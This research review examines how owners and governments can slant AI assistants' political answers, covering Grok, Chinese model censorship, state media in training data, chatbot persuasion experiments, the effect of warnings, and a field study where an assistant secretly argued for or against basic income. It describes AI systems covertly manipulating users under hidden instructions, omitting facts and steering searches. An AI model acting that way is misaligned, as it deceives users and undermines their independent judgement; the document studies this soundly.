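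Grok showed a possible tilt in the other direction in October, when researchers forced it to choose candidates in nearly 500 American races and it picked the Republican 92 percent of the time, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026). By November, Grok's maker was called SpaceXSI, and its coding tool had leaked sensitive data from thousands of users, a security failure unrelated to political slant (Dent, *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data*, 2026).

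### Refusals and omissions in Chinese models

Chinese law gives the government much more direct control over the country's assistants than Musk's complaints give him over Grok. Waight and colleagues recall that when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, people around the world noticed how closely its answers matched the government's preferences. Users soon found that it would not discuss the 1989 crackdown around Tiananmen Square.

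The study *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* found that Chinese models refused to answer questions about Chinese politics more often than non-Chinese models did. When they did answer, they left things out, and their replies were shorter and less accurate.

A user can see a refusal. If an assistant answers questions about Chinese politics in 1988 but refuses questions about June 1989, she learns that the subject is sensitive. She can then ask a foreign assistant or look for a book, much as East Germans could check their own news against West German broadcasts. Researchers can also count refusals fairly easily by putting the same questions to many models.

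An omission gives her no such clue. Suppose she asks for a history of student movements in China, and the answer covers 1919 in detail, then moves on to the universities of the 2000s. Every sentence may be true, and she would notice the gap only if she already knew about the 1989 protests. To measure omissions, researchers first have to decide what a complete answer would contain, and people with different politics will disagree about that.

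Omission is therefore better than refusal for an owner who wants to avoid suspicion, but refusal can serve a state's other purposes. A refusal reminds the user that the government controls the subject, which may deter her from discussing it elsewhere. Refusal is also safer for a company that could be punished for a single bad answer, because a model that writes selectively about a forbidden subject may still include something it was meant to leave out.

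Official phrasing lies somewhere in between. Someone who grew up reading People's Daily may immediately recognise "people's democracy" as a stock phrase, while a foreign student may take it for a neutral description.

### State media in American models

A government can also influence assistants made by foreign companies that don't want to help it. Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training language models, for long passages that also appeared in Chinese state-coordinated media. The media they used for comparison included about 531,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 199,000 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

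More than 3.1 million of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, or 1.64 percent, matched. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia in the collection. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, because other websites had copied much of the text. A company that excluded official websites from its training data would therefore still include most of the matching documents.

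Companies don't disclose exactly what they train on, so the researchers tested commercial models indirectly. They took 20-word phrases typical of state media, gave the models the first ten words and asked for the rest. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases correctly, which suggests that the phrases were in their training data.

In the experiment where extra training on state media made an open model friendlier to the Chinese government, the team also compared different kinds of Chinese text. The table summarises how the model answered "Is China an autocracy?" in Chinese after training on each kind.

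| Extra training | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government |
| Random Chinese web pages | Yes, the Communist Party leads the government |
| State-controlled news that the government had not scripted | No, it is a socialist state with a hybrid system |
| News scripted by the government | No, it is a democracy |

The pattern in this example held across 144 questions. All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable to the government, and the scripted news had the largest effect. The comparison helps rule out the idea that any Chinese text would have had the same effect, perhaps because Chinese writers tend to think better of China.

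In another test, research assistants compared answers that GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, gave to the same questions in Chinese and in English. They saw each pair of answers in a single language, without labels. For questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese-language version more favourable to the government 75 percent of the time. For other questions, the figure was about 50 percent, as expected by chance. An AI judge found a bigger difference in larger models, with figures of 84 percent for GPT-4o and 88 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus. These models are now old, but Waight and colleagues repeated several of their tests on the newest ones available when they published.

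They then looked at 37 countries that are home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of their main language. Where the press was less free, models tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. That correlation could have other causes, and nobody outside the companies can retrain ChatGPT without state media to see what changes. But together, the results make it likely that state media has biased these models.

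OpenAI hasn't chosen this tilt, but users may find it harder to correct for than a deliberate one. Someone who reads claims from People's Daily in an American chatbot's answer has no obvious reason to discount them, much like the African readers who did not know that an autocrat controlled their newspaper.

The problem may be worse in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which collects 118 million state media articles, finds that state media makes up as much as 17.8 percent of all web data in Uyghur, a language spoken mainly in western China. A model trained on Uyghur web data would have relatively little other text to balance the state media.

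Some developers try to remove such material. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose makers filter Russian state propaganda out of its training data. They also filter Russian text on certain topics, because Russian law suppresses opposing views, which makes even private websites disproportionately likely to repeat the official view. This is a reasonable precaution, but the developers must then decide which opinions in Russian are sincere.

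### Only the steering that people caught

Nearly every case of deliberate steering described here is one that somebody noticed, so the record is a poor guide to how often companies steer their assistants or how subtly they do it. Suppose that in one year companies make ten obvious changes and ten quiet ones, and outsiders catch nine of the obvious ones but only one of the quiet ones. The public would know of ten cases, nine of them obvious, and might conclude that owners are usually clumsy.

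The record also makes detection look faster than it is. Users caught the answers about South Africa within hours and the searches for Musk's opinions within two days, but the record began in 2025, so it can't yet include a tilt that takes five years to find.

People also watch Grok unusually closely. Its owner is famous and complains about its answers in public, its replies appear on a social network, and xAI publishes at least some of its prompts. Fewer incidents are known at other companies, though Waight and colleagues note that Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people after users publicised historically inaccurate ones. The difference could mean that other companies steer their assistants less, or that they do it better and fewer people are looking.

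People can also mistake an assistant's accidental flattery of its owner for steering, and critics of Musk have an obvious reason to assume the worst about Grok. More importantly for comparing Grok with propaganda, reporters recorded what it wrote and how people on X reacted, but nobody measured whether its answers changed readers' minds, and the users who posted screenshots were those who had noticed the slant.

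## Short experiments with biased assistants

Researchers have set up their own slanted assistants and run many short experiments to find out whether these change people's minds. The researchers typically ask people for an opinion, have them use the assistant for a few minutes, and then ask again.

### How far a chatbot can move people

The largest set of experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers instructed each model to argue for one side and let participants talk to it for up to ten turns. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people 9.4 points toward the model's side on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. Those who disagreed at the start had more room to move and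 shifted 15.2 points, with no sign of backfire on average.

The models persuaded people mainly by supplying facts. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to focus on facts and evidence, it moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they only told it to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques that human campaigners use, such as recasting an argument to suit the listener's moral values, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

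Some of these claims were false. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were accurate when it focused on facts, compared with 78 percent otherwise. The errors may be a by-product of making so many claims. Hackenburg and colleagues also told one model to make things up, and it became no more persuasive. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether lying makes a model more persuasive.

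An owner could also train an assistant to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change a listener's mind, then had the chatbot generate at least a dozen replies at every turn and send the one with the largest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching the effect of a version of GPT-4o from the year before.

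Conversation also seems to make a model more persuasive. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people about 7 points, while a conversation with it moved them about 10, and roughly two-fifths of the conversation's effect remained a month later. However, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. If people are persuaded mostly by facts, a conversation may help only when the model uses the extra turns to supply more of them.

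People's candidate preferences moved less than their views on issues. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had 2,306 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. About six minutes with the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. Bailey and Torres (2025) report that this was roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the effect lasted a month.

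Facts also mattered for one candidate in a similar experiment before Canada's 2025 election. A model arguing for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, raised the share of people who said they would vote for his side by 7.2 percentage points, but by only 2.5 points when Lin and colleagues told it to avoid facts and evidence. The same instruction did not clearly change the effect of the model arguing for his rival, Mark Carney.

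AI has since become more persuasive than most people who argue professionally. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions.

Lin and colleagues instructed the models in their experiments to be polite and argue from evidence. The models didn't gush about a politician or bring up South Africa in a conversation about baseball, so their success isn't evidence that a crude assistant would persuade anybody.

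### Did people know what the chatbot was doing?

Lin and colleagues told their American participants that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, and revealed its real instructions only in a debriefing afterwards. The persuasion therefore wasn't fully overt, even though the chatbot spent three rounds openly making the case for one candidate. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release about the study, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, but the researchers' own account of the procedure is more detailed and probably more reliable.

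Many participants must have guessed that the assistant was an advocate, but someone who expects neutrality and slowly realises this is in a different position from someone who knew from the start. These experiments show that overt arguments from an AI can persuade people, but they are a poor test of what happens when an AI or a person announces their purpose.

### Slanted answers to ordinary questions

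Most people who ask an assistant about politics want information rather than a debate. Fisher, Feng and colleagues studied this situation in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), with 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans. Each participant used a version of GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions to answer as a liberal, answer as a conservative, or stay neutral.

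In one task, participants learned about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. Four-fifths began by asking what the topic was. On topics that conservatives usually favour, the liberal model lowered support among both Democrats and Republicans. The conservative model raised support among Democrats but not clearly among Republicans, many of whom already agreed.

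On topics that liberals usually favour, the conservative model lowered support among both parties. The liberal model had no more effect than the neutral one, because the neutral model also moved people in the liberal direction. A plain explanation of a policy can evidently make people like it, so an assistant with no instructions to take sides may still change opinions.

In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover money among four services. They submitted a plan, got the model's feedback and then revised the plan. The table gives the average changes, in percentage points of the budget, among people whose model leaned toward the other party.

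| Service | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

These changes are large, although the participants had little at stake because the budget was for an imaginary city. About half of them asked the model for its opinion, which means many wanted advice and took it.

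The slant was mostly in what the models emphasised. Fisher and colleagues used another AI model to label the persuasion techniques in each conversation and found no clear difference between the three versions, which all often appealed to values and authority. But the conservative model mentioned citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one talked about an equitable society and vulnerable residents. A mayor could reasonably weigh all of these considerations, and a user who saw only one set might not notice that the other was missing.

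Afterwards, 54 percent of the people who used a slanted model said it was probably or definitely biased. That is a fairly high detection rate for a short chat, but it would also include anyone who suspects all chatbots of bias.

People who noticed the bias seemed to be swayed about as much as those who didn't. Fisher and colleagues warn that their sample may have been too small to detect a difference. Some conversations were also probably more slanted than others. If the most slanted were both the easiest to spot and the most influential, they could hide any protection people got from noticing. An experiment can avoid this problem by randomly deciding who learns about the bias, as several discussed below did.

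Users may pick up an assistant's politics even if nobody has told it to take a side. In *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), voters discussed political issues with a chatbot in conversations meant to provide information. They became as much as 5 percentage points more likely to share the chatbot's preferences. Voters who knew more about language models or followed the news more closely were no less affected.

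### Words in the user's own sentence

An assistant can influence people's opinions just by helping them write. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early test in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that was biased for or against social media and suggested how to continue their sentences. They were twice as likely as people writing alone to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant's bias, and more likely to hold that view afterwards.

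*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) extended this to 2,582 people and to subjects such as standardised testing and whether felons should vote. When one participant typed "In my view" in answer to a question about the death penalty, the assistant suggested adding that the death penalty should be illegal because the American constitution forbids cruel and unusual punishment. People who saw such suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position, on a scale from 1 to 5, than people who didn't, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

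About three-quarters of them described the suggestions as reasonable and balanced. This was understandable, since the constitutional argument against the death penalty is respectable, and a fair assistant might also mention it. The assistant was slanted because it offered arguments for only one side, and a person writing a single short essay would see only a few of those arguments.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues showed other people the same suggestions as ordinary text to test whether the writing itself mattered. The effect was weaker, which suggests that people are partly persuaded by using the assistant's arguments in their own essays. But reading the suggestions must matter too, because Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports that even people who saw them appear at the end of sentences they were writing, but used none of the text, moved toward the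 assistant's position.

Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the team had warned people about the AI's bias both before and after they wrote, and "nothing helped".

### Accusing an assistant of favouring the other party

People may also hear that an assistant is slanted when it isn't. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested the effect of such accusations on 2,144 Americans who held a common misconception about economics, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that every immigrant with a job takes one from a citizen. Each participant discussed their misconception for three rounds with ChatGPT, which had been instructed to persuade them of the view held by most academic economists without inventing evidence.

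Before the conversation, some participants saw only a waiting screen. Others read a general notice that AI systems may be biased despite their makers' efforts to prevent it. The rest read that ChatGPT had learned from data that leaned toward the party they opposed. Half of this last group also received true information about Sam Altman, who runs the company behind ChatGPT. Republicans read about his donations to Democrats and saw him with Nancy Pelosi, while Democrats read about his million-dollar gift to Trump's inauguration and saw him with Trump.

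The table shows how much people's agreement with the misconception fell, on a scale from 0 to 4. The figure for the general notice comes from the regression table in DiGiuseppe and Robison's preprint.

| What people read first | Fall in the mistaken belief | Persuasion lost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 | – |
| AI systems may be biased | about 1.17 | about 2% (could be chance) |
| ChatGPT leans toward the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
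| The same, with details about Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

Among people who had held the misconception strongly, 34.4 percent of those who had read nothing beforehand completely changed their minds, compared with 22.1 percent of those who had read the version about Altman.

That version also led people to write more and to argue more with ChatGPT, judging by another AI model's comparisons of the transcripts. But they still moved toward ChatGPT's position, most of the way that unwarned people did, so they discounted its messages but the messages didn't backfire. This weakens the idea that messages backfire because people argue back.

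The discount was mostly undeserved, because ChatGPT was defending a view that most economists share. Like the listener described earlier, these people expected more slant than there was and so learned too little. DiGiuseppe and Robison point out that Trump and Musk have both accused AI of being "woke". Whatever their motives, an owner could gain from such accusations if they led people to disbelieve his competitors' assistants, even if his own became no more persuasive.

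Such accusations also hurt the company that makes the assistant. The version about Altman slightly reduced people's trust in AI chatbots in general and made them less willing to use one again to challenge their opinions.

The details about Altman added little. The difference between 23 and 28 percent could easily be chance, so people may not need to know an owner's politics to discount his assistant, as long as they hear that it leans against their own. But Altman has given money to both sides, and most people probably had no strong opinion of him. Learning that Musk owns an assistant might have a larger effect.

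### A warning about motives

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found a larger effect from a four-sentence lesson in AI literacy that didn't mention any party. The lesson explained that language models can sound convincing without being accurate or balanced, that they may have motives other than accuracy, and that somebody can instruct them to persuade or manipulate by emphasising one side of an issue.

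In one experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In another, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Both models tried to change people's minds. Across the two experiments, warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48 percent, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Trust in AI didn't clearly fall, so people seem to have become warier of this kind of conversation rather than of AI in general.

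Some participants in the second experiment also read a sentence in bold saying which way the AI would argue. One version said the AI had instructions to make them agree that the country would have fewer problems if it emphasised traditional family ties. The sentence made no measurable difference, although the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

The figure of one half is rough. When Orchinik and Rand combined their results in points instead of percentages, the warnings removed 2.1 points, only a quarter of the average change of 8.4 points among unwarned people. That average could have been anywhere from 0.5 to 16.3 points.

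Some of that change was probably not persuasion. The AI argued against each participant's first answer unless it was near the middle of the scale, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the next time even if nobody argues with them. For example, unwarned people might move 8 points and warned people 4. If 2 points in each group are due to this drift toward the middle, the warning reduced persuasion from 6 points to 2, or by two-thirds. If 4 points are drift, the warning eliminated persuasion completely.

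The drift should affect warned and unwarned people equally, so it doesn't undermine the comparison between them. But it weakens the evidence that people remained open to persuasion after the warning. DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment has the same weakness, because they selected people who had just endorsed a misconception. In their case, though, the partisan warnings could have stopped persuasion completely only if drift accounted for more than 70 percent of the change among unwarned people, which seems unlikely.

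Velez and colleagues' experiment on basic income avoids this problem, because drift would also have affected the people who chatted about autumn.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a longer lesson, a 15-minute exercise in which people play the part of a language model in training. The exercise made them harder for AI to persuade, and they reported understanding AI better. But neither their reported understanding nor their trust in AI explained the drop in persuasion.

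### Why some warnings work and others don't

DiGiuseppe and Robison's results suggest that people become sceptical when told that an assistant is on the other side, but disregard a general notice that it may be biased. They assigned the warnings at random, so the difference is convincing within their experiment. But Orchinik and Rand's general warning worked without a partisan cue, and naming the direction of the argument had no measurable added effect, so a warning can work without identifying the assistant as an opponent.

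Chance probably doesn't explain why the results for the two general warnings conflict. DiGiuseppe and Robison's data suggest that their general notice reduced persuasion by no more than about 17 percent, while Orchinik and Rand estimate that their general warning reduced it by 33 to 58 percent.

The two warnings gave different reasons for caution. DiGiuseppe and Robison described AI systems as helpful tools and bias as a flaw that AI companies try to remove. Orchinik and Rand told people that somebody might have instructed the AI to manipulate them. Readers have more reason to suspect that the next argument is one-sided after the second warning, because it leads them to expect an advocate rather than occasional mistakes.

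This explanation is plausible, but neither team compared a warning about mistakes with one about motives. The experiments also differed in other ways, and people may find it easier to resist an AI's opinion on family values than its explanation of why trade deficits don't make a country poorer.

Warnings about mistakes do help with some tasks. In the three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, people judged from the colour of cells in a tissue sample whether a patient had a disease. At first, they usually had advice from an AI that tended to err in one direction. A warning that the AI could be wrong made them less likely to pick up its bias. They could check the advice by looking at the cells, but people can't check an argument against the death penalty that way.

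The difference between mistakes and motives might also explain why warnings about the writing assistant failed. Science News compares one of the team's warnings to the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, which many people have learned to ignore. But Naaman says the team told people outright that the AI was biased, so vague wording may not be the whole explanation.

The other difference is what the user was doing. ChatGPT argued against something people had just said they believed, so they could see the disagreement and decide how much weight to give the other side. The writing assistant completed users' own sentences. Someone who has just written that the death penalty is unconstitutional may regard that as her own view, and so not discount it as coming from the assistant.

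The same suggestions had a weaker effect when people read them as ordinary text, so the writing assistant did more than expose people to arguments. That supports part of this explanation, but it doesn't show that the warnings failed because people were writing with the assistant. To show that, researchers would need to find that a warning protects people who only read the suggestions but not people who write with them.

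If that is true, an owner would meet less resistance by slanting the drafts an assistant helps people write than by having it argue with them. Slanted drafts would also reach people who never ask the assistant about politics, such as a teacher who wants help with a letter to the school board about standardised tests.

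## Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive assistant

In the short experiments, people discussed politics with an assistant because researchers paid them to. An owner who wants to influence ordinary users has to wait for politics to come up, or have the assistant raise it and risk the kind of attention Grok got. Velez and colleagues built their own assistant to find out how much an owner could influence users by waiting. Voters used it for about three months in the summer of 2026, and for the last eight weeks it had secret instructions to change some of their minds.

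### The hidden instruction

The researchers emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up. The assistant worked much like ChatGPT, with web search, voice conversations and an app. It ran on two existing models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. People who already used another assistant could import a summary of their preferences from it.

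For the first four weeks, participants earned money by using the assistant for tasks such as planning a trip, so that they would be used to it before any attempt to persuade them about basic income. Their trust in it rose only slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active participants into three groups. A control group of 1,106 kept using the ordinary assistant, while a covert group of 1,422 got one with a hidden instruction. The other 632 used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks and then, in the final survey, had a single openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot.

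Velez and colleagues chose universal basic income because they expected opinions on it to be easy to change. American politicians rarely discuss it, so voters' views are less settled than on abortion. It also fits into conversations about jobs, money or automation. AI companies have a plausible interest in it too. OpenAI's Sam Altman chairs a non-profit that studies such payments as a response to jobs lost to AI.

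The assistant always took the side opposite the participant's. If a participant opposed basic income, the assistant was instructed to support the policy and "gently guide the conversation toward supporting it". When a conversation already touched on something like taxes or poverty, the assistant would explain what basic income was and add a sentence or two in its favour, at most once per conversation. Otherwise, it didn't bring up basic income. With participants who supported the policy, it argued against it in the same way. Another model checked each mention and deleted closing paragraphs that seemed forced.

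For example, someone who asked whether automation threatened her bookkeeping job might have got ordinary career advice with a remark about basic income near the end. This is about as subtle as a steered assistant can be while still arguing for anything, and far from Grok's overt answers about South Africa.

### What it changed

After eight weeks, the covert group had moved 0.034 SD (0.05 points on a five-point scale) further toward the assistant's side than the two groups that used the ordinary assistant. One overt conversation moved people 0.36 SD, about ten times as far.

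| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in views on basic income | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Shift on a yes-or-no version of one item | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Felt it was trying to persuade them | +0.13 SD | +1.55 SD |
| Felt it was biased | +0.12 SD | +1.28 SD |
| Combined rating of the assistant or chat | −0.08 SD | −0.45 SD |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from almost exactly 0 to 0.069 SD, and it counts as statistically significant because Velez and colleagues had registered a one-sided test, meaning they tested only for movement toward the assistant's position. On the yes-or-no item, the true change could be anything from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7. Surveys during the eight weeks showed no clear effect in any week and no sign that one was building.

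The average also combines two opposite campaigns. People who had opposed basic income moved 0.057 SD toward it, while people who had supported it moved 0.022 SD away. A real owner would have only one position and mainly need to win over people who disagreed with it, so the figure for one side may be the relevant one. The difference between the two shifts could easily be chance, but basic income was easier to suggest as a solution than to bring up just to criticise. Participants whose assistant favoured the policy averaged 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, compared with 1.8 for those whose assistant opposed it. When criticising the policy, the assistant also tended to acknowledge its benefits before raising doubts.

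### Correcting for how rarely it came up

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to come across a mention of basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. For all three groups, they then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested conversations about money and the economy on the home page. By the end, 60 percent of the covert group had seen at least one mention. The researchers estimate that reaching this share without the changes would have taken another 11 weeks.

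Even so, the assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of the covert group's conversations. The average participant had about two such conversations out of 65, and 40 percent had none. Some mentions were too hedged to count as arguments. According to an automated classifier, the assistant clearly argued its side in an average of 1.2 conversations per person.

The figure of 0.034 SD is an intent-to-treat effect. To estimate the effect on the people the message actually reached, the researchers divided by the increase in the share of people who heard the assistant argue its side, which was 51 percentage points among those who answered the final survey:

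$$\text{effect on people reached} = \frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.07 \text{ SD}$$

If 51 people in every 100 heard the argument and the other 49 didn't move, those 51 must have moved about twice as far as the average for all 100. This assumes that the hedged mentions had no effect. If they also moved people, the message reached more than 51 percent, and the effect per person reached was smaller. Dividing by 60 percent instead gives 0.057 SD per person reached.

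The rarity of the assistant's passing remarks therefore explains a factor of about two in the tenfold gap between covert and overt persuasion, and something else explains the remaining factor of about five. If the assistant had made such remarks to everyone, it would probably still have moved them by only about 0.07 SD.

### Why the remarks did so little

The models themselves were able to persuade people. Before the experiment, the researchers had 1,000 people from Prolific, a survey recruitment website, have one conversation about either basic income or something unrelated. DeepSeek moved people's views by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude by 0.82.

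In the field experiment, the sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 words in the overt one. Participants who heard the covert argument at all heard it in 2.7 conversations on average, or very roughly 150 words over eight weeks. They got around 70 percent as much text as the overt group, but their views shifted about a fifth as much. It probably matters that the words came as asides in conversations about something else. Two sentences at the end of some career advice also leave little room for the facts that make chatbots persuasive.

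Timing may explain much of the rest. The overt group answered the questions immediately after the conversation, while most of the covert group had last heard about basic income days or weeks earlier. Among participants who had given the assistant an opening within 24 hours of the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099 SD, or 0.14 SD after correcting for exposure. Among those with an opening in the previous week, the corrected effect was 0.087 SD. The effect appears to fade over time, but the comparison is only suggestive because participants' own behaviour determined which group they were in.

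Overt persuasion fades too. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, about two-fifths of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If the 0.36 SD effect of an overt conversation faded at the same rate, 0.14 SD would remain. Covert remarks from several weeks ago (0.07 SD) would then have about half the effect of an overt conversation from the same time, rather than a fifth. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks after the end, which could have settled this, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

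They also tested whether people who heard more arguments changed their views more. They replayed each participant's earlier conversations to predict how often the assistant would find an opening to persuade. The top third of the group by predicted openings later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but their views changed no more than the bottom third's did.

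This is only weak evidence that repetition is useless. If 1.2 persuasive conversations produced an effect of 0.034 SD, one more should add about 0.03 SD, which is smaller than the comparison's margin of error. People who often talk about economics may have firmer opinions about it, which would hide any effect of repetition.

### What users noticed

Users noticed something even though the instruction was so restrained. The covert group was 0.13 SD more inclined than the control group to say that the assistant was trying to persuade them, and 0.12 SD more inclined to call it biased. They were also 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it and 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it to a friend. Each difference is 0.12 to 0.15 points on a five-point scale.

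Those averages don't show whether a few users became very suspicious or many became slightly so. The results are also marginal, with adjusted p-values of 0.049 against the usual cutoff of 0.05. The researchers added the questions only a week before the final survey.

Neither users' trust in the assistant nor their use of it measurably changed. The covert group sent about four fewer messages per person over the eight weeks, with a range from 14 fewer to 6 more. But all participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, so even those who had come to like the assistant less had a reason to keep using it. An owner would care more about what people do when they aren't being paid, but the experiment only measured what participants said they intended to do.

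Covert persuasion had no obvious advantage over overt persuasion in how much it changed views relative to the suspicion it raised. The covert assistant moved views by 0.034 SD and perceived persuasive intent by 0.13, a ratio of about 0.26. The overt conversation moved them by 0.36 and 1.55, a ratio of about 0.23. Taken at face value, these figures mean that hiding the purpose reduced persuasion and suspicion in nearly the same proportion, so an owner who chose subtlety would only get less of both.

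The ratios are too unreliable to support that conclusion. The covert effect could be anywhere from zero to 0.069 SD, so its ratio could be anywhere from zero to about 0.5. One group rated an assistant it had used for months and the other rated a chat it had just finished, so a standard deviation of suspicion doesn't mean quite the same thing in both groups. The result also depends on the denominator. Dividing persuasion by the fall in the combined rating instead gives 0.43 for the covert assistant and 0.79 for the overt chat, which makes overt persuasion look nearly twice as efficient.

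Another test suggests that open advocacy would annoy people in everyday conversations. Velez and colleagues took 437 real messages that had led the covert assistant to mention basic income, and had DeepSeek answer them again under the overt instruction. They scored both answers with a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people would prefer. The covert answer scored higher in 67 percent of cases, and in 80 percent of those where the overt answer brought up basic income. Survey participants tolerate a chatbot's lecture because it is part of the task, but someone who wants help with a budget may not.

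### How often people talk about politics with an assistant

An owner who doesn't want the assistant to change the subject depends on users to bring up the topic. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations with its assistant, Claude, from one week in late September. About 0.51 percent of American conversations concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent asked whom or what to vote for. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would ask for voting advice about once in 19 years.

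Conversations on the researchers' own platform were similar. About 0.7 percent concerned the midterm elections. Immigration came up in 0.3 percent and abortion in 0.04 percent. Economic problems came up in 1.8 percent, so basic income was relatively easy to slip in.

Averages over ordinary weeks understate how often people ask AI assistants about elections when one is near. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), more than 5 percent of American conversations with Claude on Election Day were about elections or voting, about ten times the September share. Most people asked for information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. But on judicial races and ballot measures, they were much more likely to ask Claude to weigh the options or help them decide. Voters tend to know little about these contests, so those who got a slanted answer would be less likely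 to have already made up their minds than in a Senate race.

The share seems to be growing. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* put election-related activity at just over 1 percent of use in the weeks before that year's presidential vote, though that figure includes products other than the Claude app.

The estimated share of political conversations also depends on what counts as politics. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, which uses a different Anthropic dataset, puts that share at about half a percent of American conversations, 66th out of 189 topics and next to home furnishing. Only 3 percent of those political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. In states that held primaries in May, the share rose by about 20 percent, which is only about 0.1 percentage points.

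Using a broader definition that includes public policy, social issues and navigating government services, Anthropic found that 5.75 percent of conversations qualified in September. A person who has ten conversations a week would have four or five of these in eight weeks, about twice the number in which the covert assistant mentioned basic income. The user would have raised the subject each time, so the assistant could slant its answer without intruding. All these figures describe users of one company's assistant, who may not resemble the much larger number of people who use ChatGPT or Gemini.

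### Would an owner have to persuade openly?

Velez and colleagues conclude that an AI company can't persuade people much without doing so overtly, and that overt persuasion is easier to regulate and more likely to drive customers away. Their pilot experiment is a reason to doubt this. In July, while participants were still getting used to the assistant, the researchers secretly had it argue to half of them that social media is good for mental health and give the other half a balanced account. Participants were also paid to discuss social media with it.

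The persuasive version stressed benefits, left out harms unless the user mentioned them, steered web searches towards favourable studies and never revealed that it had taken a side. It moved people's views by 0.17 SD, about five times the effect of the covert remarks on basic income and nearly half that of the overt conversation. Three weeks later the effect was 0.10 SD, and after nine weeks it was 0.03 SD, which could be chance. The effect on one belief lasted longer than the rest, as people who had used the slanted version were still about 0.1 SD less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful eight weeks after the first survey.

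Velez and colleagues treat the pilot as similar to their overt test because participants had to discuss the subject. But the pilot's purpose was hidden, so it was covert persuasion in the sense that matters to an owner. The comparison suggests that much of the overt conversation's effect came from its being entirely about basic income, and that its openness may have contributed little. If so, an owner needs users to bring up the subject, but doesn't need to tell them that the assistant has taken a side. The pilot wasn't preregistered, though, and its participants may have guessed more about its purpose than they said.

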